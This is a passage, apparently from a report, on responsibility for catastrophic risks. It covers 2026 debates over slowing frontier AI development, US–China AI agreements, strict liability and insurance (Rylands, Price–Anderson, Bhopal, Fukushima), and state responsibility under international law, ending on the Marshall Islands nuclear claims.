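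Several AI developers took similar positions in 2026. In July, 1,224 employees of leading companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development (reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the legislation would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

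A company can also support a rule out of self-interest, since a slowdown could protect a leader from its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone outside the industry to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

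Disclosure matters because a company cannot safely agree to slow down if its rivals do unless it can check that they have. Outside evaluators working within each company could provide that evidence. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi writes that companies have so far not given evaluators the full access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The most revealing test of anyone who cites competition as an excuse is whether they will commit to stopping if others do. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks an opponent who answers every proposal for a mutual pause by saying that China would ignore a unilateral one. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it is possible to build it safely. Only the first concerns competition.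 thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If he would not, he cannot use competition as his excuse and has to defend the risk on its merits.

People who want AI development to stop also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, summarises and disputes an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander supports a global pause but thinks that persuading only the most safety-conscious companies and employees to quit would leave AI development to the others. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a more limited unilateral pause, in which a company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if others did not follow. This would test whether rivals are willing to stop, while letting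 the company limit its losses. Irving admits that it can be hard to get a company to commit to a response in advance, because its rivals' intentions may be unclear.

OpenAI stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for everyone else, though they are too short to show that a long pause would work.

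### Guardrails between governments

In 2026, governments agreed to talks on AI more readily than to limits on it. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a regular US–China AI Dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other. The White House later announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

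Xi's words did not mean that China accepted Amodei's plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Xi dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook" and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The suspicion is understandable, because the plan combines cooperation on safety with continued American restrictions on chip exports. A country is less likely to accept limits on how fast it develops AI if it thinks its rival wants to keep it permanently behind.

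Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons (KIOS, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). But neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and the new agreement doesn't limit what either country may build.

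On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to sign in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is used for good. Openness from developers and independent checks would make it easier for rivals to trust each other. But so far the proposal does not limit the speed of development or set penalties.

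*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be easiest, followed by shared testing before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. By early December 2026 the United States and China had not publicly agreed even to shared testing. The hotline is still useful because a government that learns quickly about a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

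### Whether power over the rules means a greater share

If competition leaves companies with little choice, a legislature still has one, because it can slow all the companies in its country at once, so that none loses ground to a domestic rival. It can also let them coordinate by exempting them from antitrust law, which competitors may be breaking if they agree to limit their progress. Amodei wants such exemptions, though Altman says OpenAI need not wait for one to start work on safety. This is a strong argument for giving the state the greater forward-looking responsibility. The argument is stronger still if the state also encouraged the race, because the state then contributed to a problem that it can solve.

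Competition doesn't reduce what companies owe for the precautions they skip. Companies also help decide the rules, and a company that lobbies successfully against a safety law cannot use the lack of a law as its excuse.

Companies and governments may also each wait for the other to act. The If Anyone Builds It piece *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* describes policymakers who think AI companies have the technology under control and people in the industry who expect regulation to fix the problem. Giving the state the greater share of responsibility helps only if it is clear which government must do what.

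States also differ greatly in their power over the rules. Congress could require every leading American developer to slow down, but it could not bind Chinese ones, so the United States and China share the task of ending the international race. Britain can offer its AI Security Institute's expertise and set the G20's agenda, but its share of the responsibility is smaller because it cannot order a company in California to stop a training run.

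## How the law makes companies pay for dangerous activities

Even a legislature that does not want to slow an industry down can make it pay for the harm it causes. Under *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The other main tool is safety regulation, which requires companies to take certain precautions before anything goes wrong.

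### Rylands's reservoir

The classic case on strict liability is *Rylands v. Fletcher*. John Rylands, an English mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire. They came across old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly, and in 1860 the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine nearby. Rylands had not been negligent, because he knew nothing about the shafts and had hired people he believed to be competent. The House of Lords still held him liable in 1868, reasoning that people who bring something dangerous onto their land for an unusual purpose keep it there at their own risk.

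The dam company that built in good faith over a hidden fault is in much the same position as Rylands. It would have to compensate people in the valley for the flood under strict liability, but not under negligence.

Negligence and strict liability both encourage precautions. Under either rule, a company building a dam saves money by adding a bigger spillway that costs half as much as the harm it prevents. But the victims bear any harm that remains after reasonable precautions under negligence, while the company pays for it under strict liability. Having to pay for this remaining harm also gives the company a reason to build a smaller dam, or none, whereas courts applying negligence rarely ask whether it should have built the dam at all.

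Countries apply the rule differently. English judges limited it in 1994 to kinds of damage the defendant could have foreseen, and Australia's highest court absorbed it into negligence the same year. India's Supreme Court made it stricter in 1986, after a gas leak in Delhi, by removing all exceptions for hazardous industries. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting.

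### Courts or inspectors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Knowledge usually favours liability, because a company tends to know its own plant better than an inspector does and can choose the cheapest way to make it safe. Running costs also favour liability, because inspectors have to visit every plant, while courts deal only with the few that do harm and can therefore examine each in more detail (Shavell, 2012). The other two considerations favour regulation, because a company that cannot pay, or expects nobody to trace the harm to it, has little to fear from a court. For example, a cancer that appears twenty years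 after someone breathed in a chemical may have no provable source, and the company may no longer exist.

For ordinary accidents, such as a shop customer slipping on a wet floor, liability does well on all four criteria. For a global catastrophe, it fails badly on ability to pay, and there may be no court left to hear the case. But regulators of a new technology may still know too little to write good rules. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally best when each has such defects. Regulation can set a minimum standard, and liability gives companies a reason to exceed it when they know of a danger the regulator has missed. This is a good argument against letting a company escape liability just because it followed the rules.

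### The company that cannot pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the full damages a court might order. The threat of damages therefore does not fully deter it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed how this distorts the company's decisions.

Suppose a plant has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the owner has only $10 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. The other $900 million falls on the victims or on whoever helps them.

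Suppose the owner can also reduce the risk by spending money on safety, with each further improvement costing more than the last.

| Safety spending per year | Chance of disaster | Spending plus expected harm | Spending plus what the owner expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| $40 million | 0.5% | $540 million | $90 million |
| $150 million | 0.2% | $350 million | $170 million |
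| $300 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $310 million |

The owner profits most by spending $40 million on precautions, but the risk is then two and a half times as high as it would be if the owner spent $150 million, the best amount for society. The owner may also profit from a plant that does more harm than good. If the plant earns $300 million a year before these costs, an owner who spends $40 million on precautions expects to make $210 million, even though the total cost would be $350 million with the best precautions.

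Negligence can work better than strict liability here, because taking reasonable care removes a company's liability entirely, rather than only making it less likely. If courts treated spending $150 million on precautions as reasonable care, an owner with more than about $22 billion in assets would spend it. Under strict liability, only an owner with at least about $37 billion would find that worthwhile. The $10 billion company would spend too little on precautions under either rule. Negligence also leaves the victims of a careful company without compensation, and it would not stop a careful owner from running this plant at a profit.

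Compulsory insurance can fix much of this. An insurer that can observe the owner's precautions would charge about $500 million a year for full cover if the owner spends $40 million on safety, but only about $200 million if the owner spends $150 million. The owner would then bear the plant's full social cost and would close it, because even the cheapest option costs more than the plant earns.

If the insurer cannot see the precautions, however, the premium is the same whether or not the owner takes them, and the owner saves money by spending nothing on them. The owner then has less reason to take precautions than an uninsured owner, who at least has $10 billion to lose. Shavell's example is a utility that trains its reactor operators less well because its insurer cannot judge their training. Insurers can more easily check whether a company has installed a safety device.

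Some evidence suggests that insurance requirements work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites several studies of environmental damage. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers buy bonds to cover environmental damage. Some producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and pollution fell sharply. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, and the article also proposes an insurance mandate for AI developers.

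A Texas oil well is easier to insure than a plant that could cause a catastrophe, because no insurer would sell a $100 billion policy for a single plant. Governments could instead require companies to own enough to pay for the harm they might do. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this remedy with insurance. But such a rule excludes companies that could easily cover the *expected* harm but not the worst case, and a $100 billion requirement would exclude almost every company in the world. That might be the right result for some technologies, but a legislature that wanted it could openly ban the activity instead.

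### Price–Anderson, layer by layer

In the 1950s, private insurers in the United States would insure each of the first commercial nuclear reactors for only about $60 million, and electricity companies and their suppliers did not want to risk losing everything they owned in one accident. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which guarantees victims some compensation but caps what the industry has to pay.

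The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's insurance | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million for each | $15.0 billion |
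| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | $0.75 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers add up to a cap of about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives slightly less, $15.35 billion before the surcharge, because it counts 94 reactors, leaving out a closed reactor in California whose owner still takes part in the pool.

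A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the first layer. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident uses up the $500 million, and then no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year. Victims could therefore wait almost seven years for the last of the money. After a severe release, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so the act works much like strict liability.

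The best argument for the act is that victims know where the money will come from. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, and no American accident has used up the first layer of insurance. Supporters also argue that there would have been no nuclear industry without the cap, and the industry still considers it essential for new reactors. This argument supports the act only if one thinks the country is better off with nuclear power, for instance because it replaces coal.

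Critics call the cap a hidden subsidy, because reactor owners pay nothing for protection against claims above it. Its size depends on the chance of a very bad accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion in harm, the subsidy would be worth about $840,000 per reactor per year, or $79 million for the 94 operating reactors. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be ten times as large. The critics are right that there is a subsidy, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is large enough to affect electricity prices much.

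Under the pool, the owner of a reactor that melts down pays the same $158 million as the owner of a well-run reactor elsewhere. Owners therefore have reason to watch each other, and after Three Mile Island they set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. But each owner's share of the damages is small, so the prospect of losing an expensive reactor probably encourages more care than liability does.

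Other countries require less cover. France limits a reactor operator's liability to €700 million. Germany and Japan set no limit, but Germany requires only €2.5 billion of insurance or other security, and Japan only ¥120 billion (about $750 million). Beyond those amounts, victims can recover from the operator only as much as it owns.

### What three disasters cost

| Disaster | Main harm | Main payer | Amount |
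|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Over 5,000 deaths and 500,000 injuries | Union Carbide and its insurers | $470 million |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | 11 deaths and over 3 million barrels of oil in the sea | BP | About $65 billion, including clean-up and fines |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | Over 160,000 people displaced | TEPCO, with state support | About ¥13.7 trillion ($86 billion) in compensation |

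The Bhopal disaster killed several hundred times as many people as Deepwater Horizon but cost the company responsible less than 1% as much. The payments depended on whom the victims could sue, in which country, and how much money the defendant had, at least as much as on the harm done.

In Bhopal, about 40 tonnes of poisonous gas escaped at night from a pesticide plant into the crowded districts around it. An Indian company ran the plant, and the American chemical company Union Carbide owned just over half of that company's shares. The Indian government gave itself the sole right to represent the victims and sued Union Carbide in New York, where courts awarded far higher damages than in India. In 1986 a judge there sent the case to India's courts. India sought more than $3 billion but settled in 1989 for $470 million, and Union Carbide's share price rose. Indian authorities eventually accepted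 about 570,000 claims, so the settlement came to roughly $820 per claim before interest.

In 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven former managers and staff of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary to two years in prison, though they were soon released on bail. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, never stood trial. The government tried to reopen the Bhopal settlement, but the Supreme Court refused in 2023. The court said the government itself had to make up any shortfall, and criticised it for never buying the insurance for victims that the court had ordered in 1991.

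BP hired the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon from Transocean to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. American law made BP strictly liable for the oil spill that followed, but capped damages other than clean-up at $75 million unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP waived the cap within weeks, under heavy political pressure, and promised a $20 billion fund for claims. In 2014 a judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned 67% of the fault to the company, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, which had cemented the well. Transocean had tried to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law, but ended up paying the government $1.4 billion.

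BP's case is close to how liability is supposed to work. The company's market value halved, and other oil companies could see what a blowout might cost them. But it worked only because BP was one of the richest companies in the world. A small driller with the same well would have gone bankrupt. Nobody went to prison, and taxpayers covered part of BP's $20.8 billion settlement with federal and state governments. The company could deduct about $15 billion of it from its taxable income, which saved it up to $5 billion.

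### Fukushima: the company and the state

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still displaced, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

Japan's nuclear compensation law makes the operator, in this case Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable without limit. It also directs all liability for an accident to the operator, which is known as *channelling*. Victims don't have to work out who was at fault, but everyone else is protected from liability. When a group of citizens sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, the courts rejected the claim.

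TEPCO could not pay its compensation bill on its own. Japan IR's *Tokyo Electric Power Company Holdings, Incorporated* (2026) puts the expected bill at ¥13.67 trillion, more than a hundred times the ¥120 billion of security that the law requires. The company's market value in April 2026 was about ¥1 trillion. TEPCO also has to pay for decommissioning, which pushed it to a net loss of ¥454.2 billion in the year to March 2026 (Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026)).

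The government therefore set up a public corporation in 2011 to supply TEPCO with money for compensation. In 2012 the government put another ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control of the company. TEPCO announced another compensation payment from the corporation on 25 November 2026. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are supposed to pay the money back over decades, largely out of electricity bills, so people in other regions who had no connection with TEPCO are helping to pay for its accident. The state pays the interest.

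The state pays without being legally liable. Evacuees argued that the industry ministry should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant, since a government body had warned in 2002 that a large tsunami was possible off that coast. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that the ministry would have ordered a sea wall designed for the expected wave, and that the plant would probably have flooded anyway because the real tsunami was much larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought the ministry should also have required watertight rooms for the plant's electrical equipment.

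Fukushima evacuees lost their 2022 case against the state on causation, although TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees* describes the ruling as saying that nobody could have foreseen such a tsunami. The official summary of a later case, the Tokyo High Court's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024), says that the state is not liable, whether or not it could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, because nobody had shown that using its powers would have prevented the accident. This standard makes it very hard to hold a regulator liable, because one that did nothing can argue that it would only have ordered inadequate measures.

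Lower courts have followed the ruling. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine group lawsuits in January 2026, leaving TEPCO liable but not the state. In September a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to 103 people, regardless of whether it had been negligent (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*). In October a Tokyo court awarded 212 residents ¥63 million, or about ¥300,000 ($1,900) each, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026). These sums are small because most compensation goes through an official scheme based on radiation levels and distance from the plant.

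### Fukushima: the executives

Japanese prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's former executives, but a panel of citizens forced a trial. The main issue was what the executives knew. Before the accident, a TEPCO study had estimated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima plant, and the actual wave reached about 14 metres. The three defendants answered that the estimate was unreliable and that they thought the company's safety officials had taken appropriate measures (TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster*). The second answer illustrates the problem of many hands, since the safety officials could equally have been waiting for their superiors to approve the cost of a wall. The court acquitted all three in 2019. The Supreme Court made two of the acquittals final in March 2025 (CNIC's *News Watch*), and the third defendant had died the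 year before.

TEPCO's shareholders sued on the company's behalf and at first won. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company more than ¥13 trillion, one of the largest awards ever made against individuals. The four could not have paid it, so the award mattered mainly as a judgment on their conduct and a warning to other directors. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned it, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

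The acquittals are easier to defend than the High Court's ruling, because criminal courts require more certainty before they punish anyone. A civil court could reasonably have expected executives who had seen an alarming estimate to order cheap precautions while they checked it. Strict liability has made TEPCO pay, but no final judgment has found any individual or the state at fault.

### Who stands behind the company

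Victims' chances of compensation often depend on whether a richer parent company will pay for harm its subsidiary caused. Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, and this protects parent companies as well as individual investors. Union Carbide argued that its Indian subsidiary was responsible for running the Bhopal plant. The BP unit that leased the Gulf well was also a subsidiary, but its parent company backed the settlement.

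Companies can exploit this rule by putting their most dangerous work into small subsidiaries. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to others who control the company and have assets of their own. Courts have moved slightly in this direction. In 2019 Britain's Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, partly because Vedanta may have taken on responsibility for how the mine operated. A parent company that supervises its subsidiary closely therefore runs a greater risk of liability than one that ignores it, which gives parents a reason to supervise less. Making parents liable for all catastrophic harm by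 their subsidiaries would remove that reason.

Bankruptcy can leave victims even worse off, because secured lenders are usually paid first. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt in 2011, its bondholders would have had priority over the evacuees. The rescue protected the evacuees, but it also protected the bondholders and let shareholders keep part of their investment, even though both groups had chosen to invest in a nuclear company. A government could instead let such a company fail and pay the victims directly.

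Companies that expect a rescue have less to fear from an accident. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and lists it with judgment-proofness among the reasons companies take too little care. A government that will probably pay anyway could charge for its guarantee in advance, as deposit insurers charge banks, and base the fee on each plant's safety. Under Price–Anderson, nuclear operators pay nothing for the protection above the cap.

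Public money has limits too. Japan could support TEPCO because the rest of its economy was still working and the cost was a few per cent of one year's national income. Most governments would be as unable as any company to pay for a catastrophe that did tens of trillions of dollars of damage worldwide. For risks on that scale, neither insurance nor a state guarantee can replace a regulator with the power to refuse a licence.

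## What states owe for the dangers they create or permit

A government's own courts may not make it pay damages for carelessly licensing a dangerous activity, as evacuees from Fukushima found. When the danger crosses a border, international law also applies, and a state cannot excuse its conduct under that law by showing that its own laws allowed it.

### Breach, attribution and repair

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Governments have never turned them into a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

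Under the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable when the law treats it as the state's own, and it can include a failure to act. The state must then stop the conduct, if circumstances require it promise not to repeat it, and repair any injury by restoring what it damaged, paying compensation or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology.

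A state can be responsible whether or not its act causes damage, as the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, confirmed in 2025. So a state could wrong its neighbours by carelessly exposing them to the risk of a dam failure, even if the dam never fails. It would then owe them better precautions rather than money.

The conduct of a ministry, a court or an army always counts as the state's own, but a company's conduct normally does not. It does if the company is using governmental powers that the law has given it (to run a prison, for example), if it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

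The Commission explained in its commentary that state ownership alone does not make a company's conduct an act of the state. Coal India's emissions are therefore not automatically acts of the Indian state, although the government owns most of the company. The case for attribution would be stronger if the government had used its shares to order the company to do something unlawful.

The articles also limit the excuse that a state had no choice. A state can plead "necessity" only if breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Even then, the plea fails if the state helped create the situation or seriously impaired an essential interest of the international community. A government that had helped start an arms race would find it very hard to meet these conditions.

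### What a careful state does

Private companies run many dangerous activities, so the question is often what the state should have done about them. In the early twentieth century, sulphur dioxide from a private smelter at Trail in British Columbia drifted across the border and damaged forests and crops in Washington State. The two countries agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid $350,000 under the arbitration treaty, and the arbitrators awarded another $78,000.

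Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident*, concludes from the Trail Smelter arbitration that a state may have to answer for private polluters, but that the injured state must show material damage, not merely that fumes crossed the border. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed in advance to pay whatever the arbitrators awarded.

Later courts developed the duty into one of *due diligence*. A state must use the means it has to prevent serious harm from its territory or from companies under its control, but it has not broken the duty just because harm occurs. The International Court of Justice expects states to take account of current science, assess risks, warn and consult other states, and enforce their own rules. It expects more when the danger is greater or the state has more resources.

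In 2001 the Commission also wrote articles on preventing harm across borders, which the UN General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006) reprints alongside later principles on compensation. The prevention articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm or a high probability of significant harm. A state should require a permit for such an activity, and before granting one it should assess the danger, notify any state at risk and wait up to six months for a reply. If talks fail, the first state may still go ahead as long as it takes the other's interests into account. This is much less than Hansson asked for, since people on the other side of the border may gain nothing from the risk.

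Careful states can still have accidents. For these, the Commission's 2006 principles recommend making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance or other security. If that money runs out, the state should make sure that more is available. Suppose the valley below the dam belongs to a neighbouring country:

| What went wrong | Who answers to the neighbour |
|---|---|
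| The ministry knew about the fault in the rock and hid it | The state, for its own silence |
| The company skipped repairs and the ministry never inspected | The company for the repairs, the state for failing to inspect |
| Nobody could have found the fault | The company without fault, with the state making up any shortfall |

The last row is the weakest because the principles don't bind anyone. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) observed that states had accepted liability of their own essentially only for activities in outer space. The principles also leave out damage to the global commons, which the Commission thought needed separate treatment. This omission matters a good deal for global risks because the atmosphere belongs to no state.

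### The climate opinion of 2025

The UN General Assembly, urged by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if they don't. In July 2025 the judges answered unanimously that the duty to prevent significant harm covers the climate, and that the standard of due diligence is "stringent" because the science is settled and every state is at risk.

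In its most important passage, the court said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences or subsidies. It did not ban drilling, and it emphasised that the wrong lies in breaching a duty of care rather than in emitting carbon dioxide.

Some governments had argued that they were not responsible for what private companies emit. The court replied that a state must regulate those companies and can be responsible for failing to do so, even if the companies' conduct is not treated as the state's own. This makes the distinction between state-owned and private companies much less important, since a government that cut its stake in an oil company from 51% to 49% would still have to regulate it.

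The large number of contributors is not a complete excuse either. An injured state can bring a claim against one responsible state without suing the others, but to get compensation it must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. The court rejected both some governments' claim that this link is impossible to show for climate change and other governments' request that it be presumed. Foster (2025), a law professor in Auckland, thinks the court sketched a way to prove causation.

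The sums could still be small. Suppose a storm does $1 billion of damage, of which scientists trace $200 million to global warming. Suppose a large country produced 10% of the emissions behind that warming, but would have produced 7% if it had taken proper care. Only the extra 3% results from its breach. The judges did not promise that courts would divide losses in proportion to emissions, but if a court did, the country would owe 3% of the $200 million, or $6 million.

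The court also declined to treat "polluter pays" as a general rule between states, because the climate treaties don't contain it. What each state must do now still depends partly on its past emissions, wealth and technology. But a state that wants compensation must prove a breach, so it can't claim money from other states based only on their share of emissions.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but the treaties and customary rules that the judges interpreted are, and the customary duty applies even to countries outside the climate treaties. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the court can decide a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States, Russia and China have not accepted it for disputes in general.

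On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly endorsed the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). The world's three largest oil producers, the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia, voted against. The American delegate objected that the resolution treated non-binding conclusions as obligations and intruded on each state's right to run its own energy policy. The resolution repeats the court's finding that states in breach of their obligations must end the breach and make reparation, as Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) explains.

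The UN secretary-general will report on compliance in 2027, and the Assembly will return to the subject in 2028. Climate Rights International objects in *UN* (2026) that this follow-up cannot assess whether individual states are complying. This is a serious gap because due diligence depends on what each state has done. For now, the opinion may mainly affect the legal advice governments receive. In *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*, IISD advises producing countries to stop issuing exploration licences if they want to avoid legal risk.

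### A satellite and a reactor

The clearest case of a state paying for a technological accident abroad involved a treaty that made the state liable even if it had been careful. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris, some of it radioactive enough to kill. The debris was spread over 124,000 square kilometres, and searchers recovered only about 0.1% of the satellite's power source, according to *COSMOS 954*, a Canadian government page.

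Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage it does on the ground. Canada therefore only had to show that the debris was Soviet and had done damage. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up, according to the statement of claim in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA. It claimed C$6.04 million, which covered only its extra costs, without interest. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in a settlement that, *After the Fall* notes, did not expressly admit liability. Even under the strictest rule available, and with little doubt about the cause, Canada recovered about half of its claim and about a fifth of what it had spent.

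On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The first sign to reach the outside world was contamination in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. An alarm went off at a Swedish nuclear plant two days after the explosion. Fallout then spread across Europe, and farmers had to throw away milk and vegetables. West Germany thought its losses might run into billions.

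No affected state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although the case looked strong. Soviet operators had switched off the emergency cooling system during an experiment, and the government had failed to warn anyone. In 1949 the International Court of Justice had held Albania responsible for not warning British warships about mines in its waters, even though nobody had proved that Albania laid them.

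One reason was that the Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability or accepted the court's jurisdiction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* reported within weeks that lawyers saw little chance of recovering anything. Malone thought the Soviet Union was certainly responsible but that enforcing a judgment would be virtually impossible.

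Governments also worried about their own liability. Britain considered a claim but, as Malone records, feared setting a precedent for Scandinavian countries to claim for acid rain from British power stations. This problem is likely to recur with any technology that several countries use, because every possible claimant is also a possible defendant. West Germany compensated its own farmers, so the victims' state paid rather than the state that caused the accident.

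In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states signed a convention that requires early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Agreeing on compensation was much harder. Suttenberg (2016) imagines a French reactor accident that contaminates Germany and concludes that Germany should win its claim, but probably only after years of litigation, even though the two countries are friendly.

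### The Marshall Islands

A state should be easiest to hold responsible when it does harm deliberately through its own programme. Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that it administered for the UN for most of that time. Their total yield was roughly a hundred times that of all the above-ground tests in Nevada. The military moved the people of Bikini and Enewetak off their atolls to make room for the tests. In 1954 the Castle Bravo explosion, which was more powerful than expected, dropped fallout on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik.

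When the Marshall Islands became independent in 1986, the United States accepted responsibility for compensating their citizens and provided a $150 million fund. In return, the Marshall Islands government agreed that the fund settled all past and future claims and that American courts could no longer hear them. A tribunal in the islands then assessed the damage.

| Claim | Tribunal's award | Paid from the fund |
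|---|---|---|
| Enewetak, land and hardship (2000) | $386 million | $1.6 million |
| Bikini, land and hardship (2001) | $563 million | $2.3 million |
| Utrik, land and hardship (2006) | $307 million | Nothing |
| Rongelap, land and hardship (2007) | $1,031 million | Nothing |
| Personal injuries, all atolls | About $97 million | About $74 million |

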